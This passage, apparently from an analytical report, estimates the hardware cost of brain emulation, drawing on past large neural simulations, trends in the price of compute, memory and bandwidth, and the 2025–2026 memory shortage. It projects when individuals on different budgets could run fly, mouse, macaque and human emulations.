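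The run used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes, the separate computers that make up the machine, and performed an estimated 7.31 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, just under 2 percent of what the same nodes achieve on the standard supercomputer benchmark. Each simulated second took 32 seconds to run and used about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 26 billion per neuron. The detailed scenario allows 690,000 operations per compartment, so even a neuron with 500 compartments should need only about 350 million.

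The real simulation therefore seems to have done about 75 times more arithmetic than estimated. Shorter time steps and more types of ion channel could explain part of the gap, and the published speed and operation count may come from slightly different runs. Still, the estimated operation counts for highly detailed neurons are probably too low, perhaps by a factor of ten or more.

Arkhipov thinks simulating a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, would be technically feasible on Fugaku, but he said a realistic model would need much more data.

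### Simulations with 86 billion neurons

Lu, Du and colleagues simulated 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons on 14,012 GPUs in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022, final version 2024). Each GPU had 16 gigabytes of memory, for a total of 224 terabytes. Simulating one second took 65 seconds when the neurons averaged 7 spikes per second, 79 seconds at 15 spikes and 119 seconds at 30.

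Lu and colleagues report that their model has 47.8 trillion synapses, but the real number of connections may be half that. They assigned an average of 1,000 inputs to each neuron in the cortex and other forebrain areas and 100 to each neuron in the cerebellum, which adds up to 23.9 trillion, almost exactly half the reported number. The most likely explanation is that they counted each connection twice, because every connection in the model acts through two types of receptor. Either way, the model has far fewer connections than the 170 trillion estimated for a human brain. Lu and colleagues found that ten times as many synapses required about nine times as much hardware, so simulating all 170 trillion would take roughly 45,000 to 90,000 of the same GPUs.

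To check the model against biology, the team used brain scans of one man, the paper's senior author. They adjusted the model until its simulated blood-oxygen signals resembled his at rest, reaching an average correlation of 0.93. This is weak evidence of biological accuracy, because the model was fitted to the same signals used to judge it. The team also did this fitting on a smaller version with 200 million neurons.

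In a second, more informative experiment, the man rated 30 pictures by how pleasant he found them, and the team fitted only the input to the model's visual cortex. The correlation was 0.98 there but averaged 0.53 across the brain. Ratings predicted from the model's activity correlated with his real ones at 0.575. The model evidently carries some information from the visual cortex to other regions, but the scans are too coarse to show whether individual neurons behave correctly.

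In *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, a commentary on this work, Wang and Aimone (2024) point out that the simulation had about a tenth of the brain's synapses and used about a tenth of the computing power of an exascale machine (10¹⁸ FLOP/s). They conclude that today's largest computers are roughly big enough to model every synapse. They also expect that adding learning and dendrites could eventually make neurons require more computation than synapses.

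In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a newer simulation with more than twice as many synapses. It had 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and ran on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They based the wiring on brain scans and chose connection strengths and delays at random. Their only biological check was to plot the spikes of 5,638 neurons and compare a normal state with an epileptic one by eye. They report about 2,900 seconds of computation but not how much brain time they simulated, so the real-time factor is unknown.

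The paper is more useful for explaining why large simulations are slow. The average message between processors was only 357 bytes, but the network links reach full speed with messages of several kilobytes. Sent separately, such small messages would use about 4 percent of a link's capacity. Feng and colleagues bundle messages that are going the same way. They also send spikes while other calculations continue, which is possible because each spike has a natural delay before it arrives. The program ran 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as with standard communication methods.

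They also developed a version of procedural connectivity. Together with a more compact index, it cut memory use to 22 percent in a smaller test. It works only for synapses that are random and never change, so someone running a scanned brain could not use it.

### Energy and brain-like chips

The best comparison of hardware comes from a model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of surface, with 77,000 integrate-and-fire neurons and 300 million synapses. Many laboratories have run it since 2018, measuring the energy used per synaptic event, which is one spike arriving at one synapse. The table gives some of the results that Senk and colleagues collected.

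| Hardware | Year | Real-time factor | Energy per synaptic event (microjoules) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 server processors | 2018 | 2.5 | 9.9 |
| SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 2019 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| 2 server processors | 2022 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| RTX 4090 graphics card | 2023 | 0.27 | 0.074 |
| 35 FPGAs | 2023 | 0.05 | 0.048 |

Energy use fell 200-fold in five years because both chips and programming improved. The FPGAs still use 60,000 to 2.5 million times more energy per event than a real brain, which uses between 19 and 760 femtojoules.

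At the graphics card's rate, with one spike per synapse per second, simulating a fly brain in real time would take about 4 watts, a mouse brain 16 kilowatts, a macaque brain 1 megawatt and a human brain 13 megawatts. The mammal figures are probably too low because the benchmark fits on one card and so includes no energy for communication between cards. Its neurons also fire about three times per second, which spreads the fixed energy of updating them over more events than one spike per second would. Running a simulation more slowly reduces the power but not the energy for each second of brain time, so an hour of a mouse's life would take at least 16 kilowatt-hours at any speed.

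Neuromorphic chips do not yet have a clear advantage. SpiNNaker, from the University of Manchester, performed well in 2019 for a chip made with very old manufacturing technology. Its successor, SpiNNaker 2, should be about ten times more efficient. It would then use 0.06 microjoules per event, hardly better than the 2023 graphics card. BrainScaleS, a German system that represents each neuron with its own analogue circuit, used 0.012 microjoules per event and ran 10,000 times faster than real time, but only on a scaled-down version of the benchmark.

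Intel's Hala Point has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and draws at most 2,600 watts. Each chip is rated for a million neurons and 111 million synapses. The fly brain simulation used 12 chips, with 11,500 neurons and 1.25 million connections per chip, about a ninetieth of the rating. At that density, Hala Point would hold 96 fly brains, or 13 million neurons, less than a fifth of the number in a mouse brain. Better software could increase the density. Wang and colleagues filled only 56 percent of the chips' memory because the lists used to route spikes reached their size limit first.

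An individual cannot easily buy Hala Point or a SpiNNaker 2 machine. Hala Point is a research prototype, and Intel provides Loihi 2 hardware to research partners instead of selling it to the public. SpiNNcloud, a company in Dresden, sells SpiNNaker 2 machines to laboratories and businesses. Hobbyists can buy graphics cards and FPGA boards, which have performed at least as well so far.

### Measured and theoretical cost

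The table compares the main simulations.

| Simulation | Neurons | Connections | Neuron model | Hardware | Real-time factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fly brain, Brian 2 | 140,000 | 15 million | Integrate-and-fire | Ordinary processor | 4.4–14 |
| Fly brain, Loihi 2 | 140,000 | 15 million | Integrate-and-fire | 12 chips | 0.05–5.8 |
| Fly brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | 25.6 million | Integrate-and-fire | 1 FPGA | 0.87 |
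| Macaque visual cortex | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion, regenerated | Integrate-and-fire | 1 graphics card | Far above 1 |
| Mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | 145,728 nodes of Fugaku | 32 |
| Human scale, 2024 | 86 billion | 24–48 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | 14,012 GPUs | 65–119 |
| Human scale, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | 18,432 nodes of LineShine | Not reported |
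| Human scale, 2005 | 100 billion | Regenerated | Izhikevich | 27 processors | 4.2 million |

The memory estimate of 16 bytes per synapse fits real simulations fairly well. Lu and colleagues had 224 terabytes for their connections, or between 5 and 9 bytes each. CerebroSim's full-scale model needed at least 4,608 nodes with about 2,650 terabytes in total, or 27 bytes per synapse. The comparison is rough because Feng and colleagues do not say whether the CerebroSim run stored its synapses or regenerated them.

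Speed is much further from the theoretical maximum. CerebroSim sustained 24.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about 1 percent of its nodes' peak, and the mouse cortex simulation reached just under 2 percent. Lu and colleagues' GPUs performed useful arithmetic at only roughly 0.1 percent of their peak, counting ten operations per arriving spike and about 40 per neuron in each millisecond. Estimates based on a machine's peak FLOP/s should therefore assume that a brain model will use at most 1 or 2 percent of it.

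Memory bandwidth predicts the running time better. If the card must move 64 bytes for each arriving spike, plus the neurons' own values, a graphics card that moves a terabyte per second should need about 0.08 seconds to simulate one second of the cortical benchmark. The RTX 4090 took 0.27 seconds, 3.4 times as long. This fits the earlier assumption that a chip can use only 10 to 30 percent of its bandwidth because synapses are scattered in memory, so the single-chip estimates need no further correction.

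Large clusters fall further short of the speed their bandwidth allows. On the same assumptions, and with neurons updated once per millisecond, Lu and colleagues' GPUs had enough bandwidth to simulate one second of activity in 2.2 seconds at the lowest firing rate and 8.4 seconds at the highest. The actual runs took 30 and 14 times as long as those limits. If the true number of connections is only 24 trillion, the multiples rise to about 50 and 27. Scattered memory access explains a factor of 3 to 10. The rest comes from communication and waiting between chips, and is probably a factor of around 5 but could be anything from 1.5 to 17.

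The earlier estimates implied that a machine just large enough to hold a mammal's brain would run it up to two and a half times slower than real time. Another factor of 5 makes that about 12 times slower for a macaque or a human, or about 40 times if the losses are at the top of the range. The real figure could be worse at first. A straight line through Lu and colleagues' three running times suggests that a simulated second would have taken nearly 50 seconds even with almost no spikes, so most of the delay at low firing rates came from fixed work at each step. CerebroSim's methods may remove much of that delay.

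It is reasonable to assume that early emulations of a macaque or human brain on such a machine would run 10 to 50 times slower than real time. A mouse emulation needs only dozens of chips, so it should lose less time to communication between them and might run 3 to 10 times slower than real time. Nobody has yet tested the mouse estimate with a whole mouse brain.

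## How fast is suitable hardware getting cheaper for individuals?

Over the past two decades, the arithmetic speed per dollar of graphics cards has grown tenfold about every seven to nine years. Memory has improved about half as fast, and memory bandwidth more slowly still. But since late 2025, the hardware an individual would need has become more expensive because AI data centres are buying much of the world's memory.

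### Prices in late 2026

The fastest consumer graphics card is Nvidia's RTX 5090. It performs about 105 trillion 32-bit operations per second and has 32 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 1.8 terabytes per second. It went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999. In mid-November 2026, the cheapest one at Newegg cost $6,599 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*). The cheapest complete computer containing one cost $8,299 (Athow, 2026, *The cheapest RTX 5090 PC this Black Friday is somehow $8,299*).

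The next card down, the RTX 5080, is better value than the 5090. Kampman (2026), in *This $1799 MSI RTX 5080 is the cheapest we've seen all week*, found one for $1,799, hundreds of dollars below the next-cheapest offers. At that price, it costs little more than a quarter as much as the 5090 and has about half the speed, memory and bandwidth. It would still take up nine-tenths of a $2,000 budget, leaving about $200 for the rest of the computer.

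The table compares the two cards with the H100, the data-centre chip used in the earlier estimates, at its 2025 price of about $26,000.

| Hardware | Price | Billion FLOP/s per dollar (32-bit) | Cost per GB of memory | Bandwidth per $1,000 (GB/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTX 5090 | $6,599 | 16 | $206 | 270 |
| RTX 5080 | $1,799 | 31 | $112 | 530 |
| H100 | $26,000 | 2.6 | $325 | 130 |

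Ordinary computer memory (DRAM) is much cheaper per gigabyte. In BottleneckPC's *Best RAM Deals November 2026* (2026), the cheapest 32 gigabytes of DDR5, the current type, cost $488, or about $15 per gigabyte. MemRadar's *CORSAIR Vengeance RGB DDR5 32GB 6000MHz CL38 Price History* gives a median of $18.74 per gigabyte across DDR5 kits on 5 December. Larger kits can cost more per gigabyte. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Memory prices climb 500% in 12 months* gives a price of $3,399 for 128 gigabytes, or about $27 per gigabyte.

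Ordinary memory is slower. A desktop with DDR5 moves about 0.1 terabytes per second, a nineteenth as much as the RTX 5090. Some desktops combine large memory with higher bandwidth. In 2025 Apple sold a Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory and 0.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth for $9,499. Per gigabyte, the whole machine cost about as much then as DDR5 alone does now.

Used servers are another option, since many take older DDR4 memory. BottleneckPC lists 16 gigabytes of desktop DDR4 at $130, about $8 per gigabyte, so a terabyte at that rate would cost around $8,000. Server modules are a separate market, so their prices may differ.

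Flash memory, the kind in solid-state drives, cost roughly 5 to 8 cents per gigabyte before the shortage and probably still costs less than 20 cents. It is a hundred times cheaper than DRAM but too slow for most purposes. A mouse model with fixed weights and the simplest synapses might need only eight bytes per synapse, or 1.8 terabytes. If each neuron fires once per second, the program has to read all of that data for every simulated second, which takes a fast drive about four minutes. Synapses that change with use would be impractical because the program would constantly write to the drive, and flash wears out after a limited number of writes.

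People who only want a short run can rent. In 2025 an H100 typically cost $2 to $3 an hour to rent. At $2.50 an hour, $2,000 paid for 800 hours on one chip, or about 18 hours on the 44 chips that a mouse emulation needs. At that rate, buying becomes cheaper than renting after about 14 months of continuous use, not counting electricity.

American households pay about 18 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity. An RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts, so running one all year costs about $900. Emulating a mouse or human would cost far more. At the energy use measured on a 2023 graphics card, the electricity for each simulated hour would cost $3 for a mouse and about $2,300 for a human. Eighteen days of simulated human life would cost $1 million in electricity.

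### The memory shortage

Contrary Research dates the first price rises to early September 2025, when storage makers including Sandisk raised prices by 10 percent. Micron, one of the main DRAM manufacturers, followed within two weeks with a 30 percent increase. In October, reports emerged that OpenAI planned to take up to 40 percent of the world's DRAM output through deals with Samsung and SK Hynix.

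Manufacturers have also moved production from ordinary memory to the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits beside AI chips, as Deloitte describes. Micron went further and closed its consumer brand, Crucial, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

A 64-gigabyte Crucial memory kit had a median price of about $178 in 2024 and $184 in 2025, with a low of $131 in May 2025, according to MemRadar's *Crucial 64GB DDR5 5600MHz Price Tracker*. By October 2026 it cost $1,245. News reports give different percentage increases mainly because they start from different dates. TechSpot cites a J.P. Morgan estimate of a rise of more than 400 percent since the start of 2024, while the kit's price rose almost tenfold from its lowest point.

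The next table shows how much DDR5 each private budget buys at that kit's 2025 median price and at the current DDR5 median. It leaves out the cost of a machine to hold the memory.

| Budget | 2025 | December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2,000 | 0.7 TB | 0.1 TB |
| $20,000 | 7 TB | 1.1 TB |
| $1 million | 350 TB | 53 TB |

Graphics cards contain memory too, but that explains only part of their price rise. At the median DDR5 price, 32 gigabytes cost $600, while the price of an RTX 5090 has risen by $4,600. The card uses a faster type of memory that is presumably more expensive, but scarcity of the card itself probably matters more. Its price is also still rising, from $5,090 in September (TechSpot, *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090*, 2026).

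Memory prices look unlikely to fall before 2028. Industry sources expect the leading manufacturers' DRAM supply to shrink by 30 to 50 percent over the next two to three quarters (Han, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, 2026). The market research firm TrendForce expects contract prices to rise 10 to 15 percent for DRAM and 15 to 20 percent for flash in the last quarter of 2026 (Evertiq, *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens*, 2026). Compounding its forecasts for each quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026) gives DRAM prices 8 to 31 percent higher at the end of that year than at the start. Counterpoint, a rival firm, expects prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027.

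### Long-run trends

The most useful measure of how fast arithmetic is getting cheaper is the number of ordinary 32-bit operations per dollar. The research group Epoch AI assembled data on 470 graphics processors (GPUs) released between 2006 and 2021. According to a summary by Hyperbolic, a company that rents out GPUs, operations per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across all the processors and every 2.07 years for those popular in machine learning. At these rates, a tenfold increase takes 8.2 and 6.9 years respectively.

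Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) adjusts a newer Epoch AI dataset for inflation. In Ponce's chart of these data, the best value available rose from about 0.5 billion FLOP/s per dollar in 2008, with Nvidia's GTX 280, to over 50 billion in 2022, with AMD's RX 7900 XTX. That is a hundredfold gain in 14 years, or tenfold about every 7 years. The RTX 5090 offered roughly the same value as the AMD card at its list price, but offers less than a third of that at its current price.

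How fast DRAM gets cheaper depends heavily on the period. The price per gigabyte fell tenfold about every 5 years between 1957 and 2020, according to AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte*, but most of that decline came early. Bergal (2020) found that since 2010 the price had fallen by only 15 percent a year in one dataset and 12 percent in another. At those rates, a tenfold drop takes 14 or 18.5 years, and the rise in the Crucial kit's price from its 2025 median cancelled 12 to 15 years of price declines.

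Stanford's *Memory Prices*, which extends one of Bergal's two datasets to the present, tracks the cheapest listing each month rather than the price a typical buyer pays. HBM has no public market, so its prices are analysts' estimates.

There is no comparable long series for memory bandwidth per dollar, but comparing two leading consumer graphics cards gives a rough idea. The GTX 280 cost $649 in June 2008, about $940 in 2025 dollars, and moved 142 gigabytes per second. The RTX 5090 moved nearly 13 times as much for a little over twice the price, a sixfold gain per dollar in under 17 years. At that rate, a tenfold gain per dollar would take about 21 years, though a different pair of cards could shift this estimate by several years. The same comparison gives 14 years for memory capacity and about 9 for arithmetic.

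| Measure | Period | Decade time (years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit arithmetic per dollar, all GPUs | 2006–2021 | 8.2 |
| 32-bit arithmetic per dollar, machine-learning GPUs | 2006–2021 | 6.9 |
| 32-bit arithmetic per dollar, best GPU available | 2008–2022 | 7 |
| DRAM per dollar, long run | 1957–2020 | 5 |
| DRAM per dollar, recent | 2010–2020 | 14–18.5 |
| Graphics card memory per dollar, list prices | 2008–2025 | 14 |
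| Graphics card bandwidth per dollar, list prices | 2008–2025 | 21 |

The memory wall therefore applies to prices as well as speeds. Arithmetic is getting cheaper faster than memory, and memory is the bottleneck for emulating mammals.

### Why figures for AI chips are too optimistic

In a newer and more encouraging series, Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 grew by 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate, performance per dollar increases tenfold in 5.8 years, with a range of 4.5 to 7.5. It grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

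The series multiplies each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles, to allow for 4-bit arithmetic being easier than 32-bit arithmetic. But the peak speed still comes from tensor cores, which process dense grids of numbers and are no use to a brain simulation. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that tensor cores and special number formats brought gains on top of the underlying 36 percent annual growth in chip speed.

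According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 from 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and offers 37 times the performance per dollar. For an emulation's owner, Nvidia's own specifications imply much smaller gains. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the GB300 performs around 80 trillion operations per second, about eight times as many as the P100, so its performance per dollar is only about 1.5 times as high. It has 288 gigabytes of memory instead of 16, which is 3.3 times as much per dollar, and its memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second is twice as much per dollar.

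This is partly because Nvidia earns high margins on these chips and designs them for customers who want tensor cores. Consumer cards have improved faster in the arithmetic that emulations use, but their advertised speeds need the same caution. Nvidia markets the RTX 5090 as performing 3,352 trillion AI operations per second, which is 32 times its ordinary 32-bit speed.

### How the 2008 forecasts turned out

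Sandberg and Bostrom's formulas forecast how much computing speed a dollar would buy, in 2007 dollars. For 2025, the commodity formula gives 1.6 billion FLOP/s per dollar and the supercomputer formula gives about 400 billion. At its list price, the RTX 5090 provided 52 billion FLOP/s per dollar, or about 81 billion per 2007 dollar after adjusting for roughly 55 percent inflation. That is about 50 times the commodity forecast and a fifth of the supercomputer forecast.

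At the November 2026 price, the card provides about 25 billion in 2007 dollars. The formulas forecast about 3 billion and 1,300 billion for that date, so the card is eight times better than the lower forecast and 50 times worse than the higher one.

The commodity formula's error is mostly in its starting value. It gives 3.3 million FLOP/s per dollar for 2008, when the GTX 280 offered over 200 times as much. Sandberg and Bostrom had based the formula on ordinary processors, and they called it a lower bound because those processors did little work in parallel. They added that cheap computers might improve faster once they did more work in parallel, which is roughly what graphics cards made possible. The formula's growth rate was slightly too fast, with a tenfold increase every 6.4 years, compared with every 7 to 9 years for real graphics cards.

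The commodity forecast used data from Linpack, a benchmark that uses 64-bit numbers. The RTX 5090 processes those at only a sixty-fourth of its 32-bit speed, delivering about 1.3 billion FLOP/s per 2007 dollar, close to the forecast of 1.6 billion. However, brain models can mostly use 32-bit numbers, so the card's higher 32-bit speed is the relevant one to compare with the forecast.

Supercomputers fell much further behind their forecast. El Capitan delivers 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and cost about $600 million, which is 2.9 billion FLOP/s per dollar. After adjusting for inflation, that is about 90 times less than the formula gives for late 2024. Between Roadrunner and El Capitan, performance per dollar took about 6.3 years to grow tenfold, compared with the forecast of 3.7 years.

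The worst forecast was for memory. Sandberg and Bostrom's trend, a tenfold improvement every 4.8 years, implied that $1 million in 2007 dollars would buy 8,000 terabytes in 2019. DRAM then cost roughly $4 per gigabyte, so 8,000 terabytes would have cost about $32 million, or 26 times the budget after inflation. Extended to late 2026, the trend implies that the same budget would buy nearly 300,000 terabytes, but at current prices it buys about 85. The trend had fitted five decades of data well, but prices stopped following it almost as soon as the roadmap appeared.

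This reverses the roadmap's conclusion that memory would become affordable long before arithmetic. At 2025 prices, emulating a human brain at level 4 would have required $19 million of RTX 5090 cards to perform 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and $23 million for 8,000 terabytes of DRAM. Now the arithmetic would cost about $32 million, using RTX 5080 cards, and the memory $150 million. An event-driven program would widen the gap.

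### Why emulations do not get cheaper as fast as AI

AI is getting cheaper far more quickly than hardware. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or tenfold in less than 11 months. At that rate, something that costs $1 billion today would cost $2,000 in about five years.

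Cheaper chips cannot account for most of this fall. If hardware improves by 49 percent a year, the other factors must cut costs almost ninefold. Developers find better training methods and data, which let a smaller model match the score of last year's larger one. They can replace the whole model as often as they like, because the customer cares only about the answers.

An emulation's owner can't reduce the hardware needed by switching to a better model, because the number of synapses in a mouse brain doesn't change from year to year and an emulation has to include them. Pruning, lower precision and distillation are the closest equivalents, but each has a limit. For example, an owner can delete unnecessary synapses only once.

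Better software also contributed to the 200-fold fall in energy per synaptic event between 2018 and 2023, though much of that fall came from moving to more suitable chips. A single card already runs fairly close to its bandwidth limit, but programmers could still speed up emulations on large clusters considerably. This would not reduce the memory needed.

For now, progress in AI is making emulation hardware more expensive, because a hobbyist who wants a terabyte of memory has to compete for it with the largest cloud companies. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash will account for 47 percent of those companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027.

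### Will the trends continue?

Memory has the weakest prospects of getting cheaper. DRAM stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor, and capacitors have been harder to shrink than transistors. Prices have fallen more slowly since 2010, long before the AI boom, so an end to the shortage would not restore the old rate of a tenfold drop every 5 years. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on AI chip components also rose from 52 percent at the start of 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025.

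Heat may limit how fast computers can do arithmetic. Sandberg and Bostrom cited a 2004 prediction that heat would become the main obstacle after 2016, with the largest machines reaching between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ FLOP/s. El Capitan is at the lower end of that range. Machines that are mostly memory can stay cooler, which would favour emulations that don't update synapses while they are inactive.

High prices, however, give manufacturers the money and the motive to expand. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) forecasts that the industry's free cash flow will reach about $300 billion in 2026, 65 percent more than in the entire previous decade. It also reports that HBM sells for nearly the same price as ordinary DRAM but costs about three times as much to make. Ordinary DRAM is therefore more profitable, which should draw some production back to it. But TechInsights expects HBM to become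 relatively more expensive, which would weaken that incentive.

Deloitte leaves open whether this is a long period of high prices or a boom that will end in a bust. Memory has been through many booms and busts, and new factories take several years to build, so a fall around the end of the decade seems more likely than permanently high prices. A bust could be very good for private buyers, because it would undo up to 0.8 of a decade time at once, the same as more than ten years of ordinary progress at the recent rate.

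Second-hand AI hardware could also make emulation cheaper for individuals. Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent $32 billion on GB300 chips in the last quarter of 2025. At the price its figures imply, about $42,000 per chip, that money bought about 220,000 terabytes of fast memory. Data centres will eventually replace these chips and could resell them, but a private buyer would need suitable racks, liquid cooling and a great deal of electricity to use them.

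For projections over the next few decades, it is reasonable to assume that arithmetic per dollar improves tenfold every 7 to 9 years and memory capacity per dollar every 14 to 18. Bandwidth per dollar could take 20 years or more to improve tenfold unless chip designers put memory closer to the processors. Memory projections should start from 2025 prices if the shortage ends and from current prices if it continues.

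## When could an individual afford to run a mouse, a monkey or a human?

The date depends mostly on how fast the emulation has to run. If a mouse emulation file existed, a hobbyist with $20,000 could already buy hardware to run it with frozen weights, about 250 times slower than real time. The same budget would not buy hardware to run a mouse in real time until about 2046 to 2061, and an individual with $1 million could not afford to run a human in real time until about 2069 to 2094.

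### The formula

A cost, a budget and a decade time are enough to calculate a date:

*date = today + decade time × log₁₀(cost today ÷ budget)*

If the hardware costs 100 times the budget, the buyer has to wait for its price to fall tenfold twice, which takes two decade times. Arithmetic, memory capacity and bandwidth get cheaper at different rates, so the wait has to be calculated separately for each. The buyer can afford the hardware at the latest of the three dates.

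An individual with $20,000 can already afford enough computing power to do the arithmetic for a mouse emulation with five-compartment neurons that fire once per second, frozen weights and an event-driven program. The emulation needs 2.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. An RTX 5080 graphics card provides 31 billion FLOP/s per dollar, so that much computing power costs about $8,400.

The 3.5 terabytes of memory needed for a mouse cost $66,000 as ordinary DDR5, or 3.3 times the budget. If prices fall tenfold every 14 to 18.5 years, a 3.3-fold fall takes 0.52 times as long (the base-10 logarithm of 3.3), so the wait is 7 to 10 years, until 2034 to 2036. At 2025 prices the same memory would cost $10,000, so the buyer could afford it as soon as the shortage ended.

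Enough bandwidth will take much longer to become affordable. Delivering the spikes moves 14 terabytes per second, but the synapses are scattered through memory, so the hardware needs a rated bandwidth of 47 to 140 terabytes per second. Updating the neurons takes another 112, for a total of about 160 to 250. On RTX 5080 cards that costs $300,000 to $470,000, or 15 to 24 times the budget. If bandwidth per dollar improves tenfold every 21 years, the buyer will have to wait 25 to 29 years, until sometime between 2051 and 2056, to run the mouse in real time.

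A machine with that much bandwidth would use only 2 to 3 percent of its rated arithmetic speed. Real brain simulations have reached 1 to 2 percent, so the estimate is at least consistent with experience.

### Dates for four brains

The next two tables give an early and a late date for each brain. The early date is based on prices returning to their 2025 level by 2030, with decade times from then on of 7 years for arithmetic, 14 for memory and 17 for bandwidth. The late date is based on the shortage never ending and prices falling from their current level, with decade times of 9, 18.5 and 25 years respectively. The bandwidth range is 21 years plus or minus four, because the central estimate comes from a single pair of graphics cards.

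The first table shows when each budget buys enough DDR5 to hold the emulation and run it slowly. Simple and five-compartment neurons need almost the same memory, so the dates apply to both.

| Brain | Memory | $2,000 | $20,000 | $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fruit fly | 0.8 GB | now | now | now |
| Mouse | 3.5 TB | 2040–2055 | 2030–2036 | now |
| Macaque | 210 TB | 2065–2088 | 2051–2069 | 2030–2038 |
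| Human | 2,700 TB | 2080–2108 | 2066–2090 | 2042–2058 |

On any given budget, an individual could afford to run a human emulation 40 to 53 years after a mouse emulation. In Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, the gap was only 11 or 19 years. They noted that slower progress in hardware would lengthen the gap between animal and human emulations, and memory has progressed far more slowly than they expected.

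The second table is for emulations that run in real time. Their synapses must sit in the fast memory of graphics cards, which costs about six times as much per gigabyte as DDR5. A plus sign means the late date falls after 2100.

| Brain | Model | $2,000 | $20,000 | $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fruit fly | Simple neurons | now | now | now |
| Fruit fly | Five compartments | now | now | now |
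| Fruit fly | Roadmap level 5 | 2043–2051 | now | now |
| Mouse | Simple neurons | 2059–2082 | 2045–2057 | now |
| Mouse | Five compartments | 2063–2086 | 2046–2061 | now |
| Mouse | Roadmap level 5 | after 2100 | 2099+ | 2070–2091 |
| Macaque | Simple neurons | 2088+ | 2071+ | 2046–2059 |
| Macaque | Five compartments | 2096+ | 2079+ | 2050–2065 |
| Macaque | Roadmap level 5 | after 2100 | after 2100 | after 2100 |
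| Human | Simple neurons | after 2100 | 2090+ | 2061–2087 |
| Human | Five compartments | after 2100 | 2098+ | 2069–2094 |
| Human | Roadmap level 5 | after 2100 | after 2100 | after 2100 |

Simplifying the neurons makes the dates only a few years earlier in most cases, because the synapses still need the same memory. Level 5 comes so late because its program rewrites every compartment 10,000 times per second. If arithmetic were the only limit, $1 million would buy a level 5 human emulation between the late 2060s and the mid-2070s, close to the roadmap's commodity date of 2068.

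These dates include only the cost of chips and memory, and assume that no time is lost in communication between chips. For a mouse, more than half of a $1 million budget would be left for servers, cables and spare capacity. For a macaque or a human, communication could easily add 15 years to the date.

Dates beyond about 2060 depend on extrapolating the bandwidth trend for much longer than the 17 years it was measured over, so they are best read as "not on present trends". A new kind of chip could change them by placing memory so close to the processors that bandwidth was no longer a limit. Memory capacity would then determine when a real-time human emulation could be run at $1 million, which would be between 2061 and 2073.

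### The roadmap's dates at private budgets

Sandberg and Bostrom's dates assume a budget of $1 million. They calculate that a "Manhattan project" spending a thousand times more would make the arithmetic dates 19.1 years earlier on the commodity trend and 11.1 years earlier on the supercomputer trend. A buyer with $1,000 has a thousandth of the original budget, so by the same correction they wait 19 or 11 years longer than a buyer with $1 million.

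A budget of $20,000 adds 10.8 years on the commodity trend or 6.3 years on the recalculated supercomputer trend, and a budget of $2,000 adds 17.2 or 10 years. Each cell in the table gives the commodity date first and the supercomputer date second.

| Brain and level | $1 million | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mouse, level 4 | 2023 / 2015 | 2034 / 2021 | 2040 / 2025 |
| Macaque, level 4 | 2037 / 2023 | 2048 / 2029 | 2054 / 2033 |
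| Human, level 4 | 2042 / 2026 | 2053 / 2032 | 2060 / 2036 |
| Mouse, level 5 | 2049 / 2030 | 2060 / 2036 | 2066 / 2040 |
| Macaque, level 5 | 2062 / 2038 | 2073 / 2044 | 2080 / 2048 |
| Human, level 5 | 2068 / 2041 | 2079 / 2047 | 2085 / 2051 |

In the roadmap, a mouse has a thousandth of a human's synapses, so running a mouse for $1,000 becomes possible in the same year as running a human for $1 million. This ratio has proved much more accurate than the roadmap's dates. By current estimates, a human emulation needs about 770 times as much memory as a mouse emulation, so an individual could run a mouse for $1,300 at the same time as a club could run a human for $1 million.

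The dates are too early, at least those based on the supercomputer trend. That trend implies that $2,000 bought enough computing for a level 4 mouse in 2025, but the roadmap's memory requirement for that mouse is 8 terabytes, which would cost about $150,000 today.

### Running slowly

Someone who cannot afford to run an emulation in real time can run it more slowly, which takes less computing power but the same amount of memory. In *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, Grace (2015) describes how the economist Robin Hanson worked out when slowing down further stops being worthwhile, which is roughly when memory becomes the main expense.

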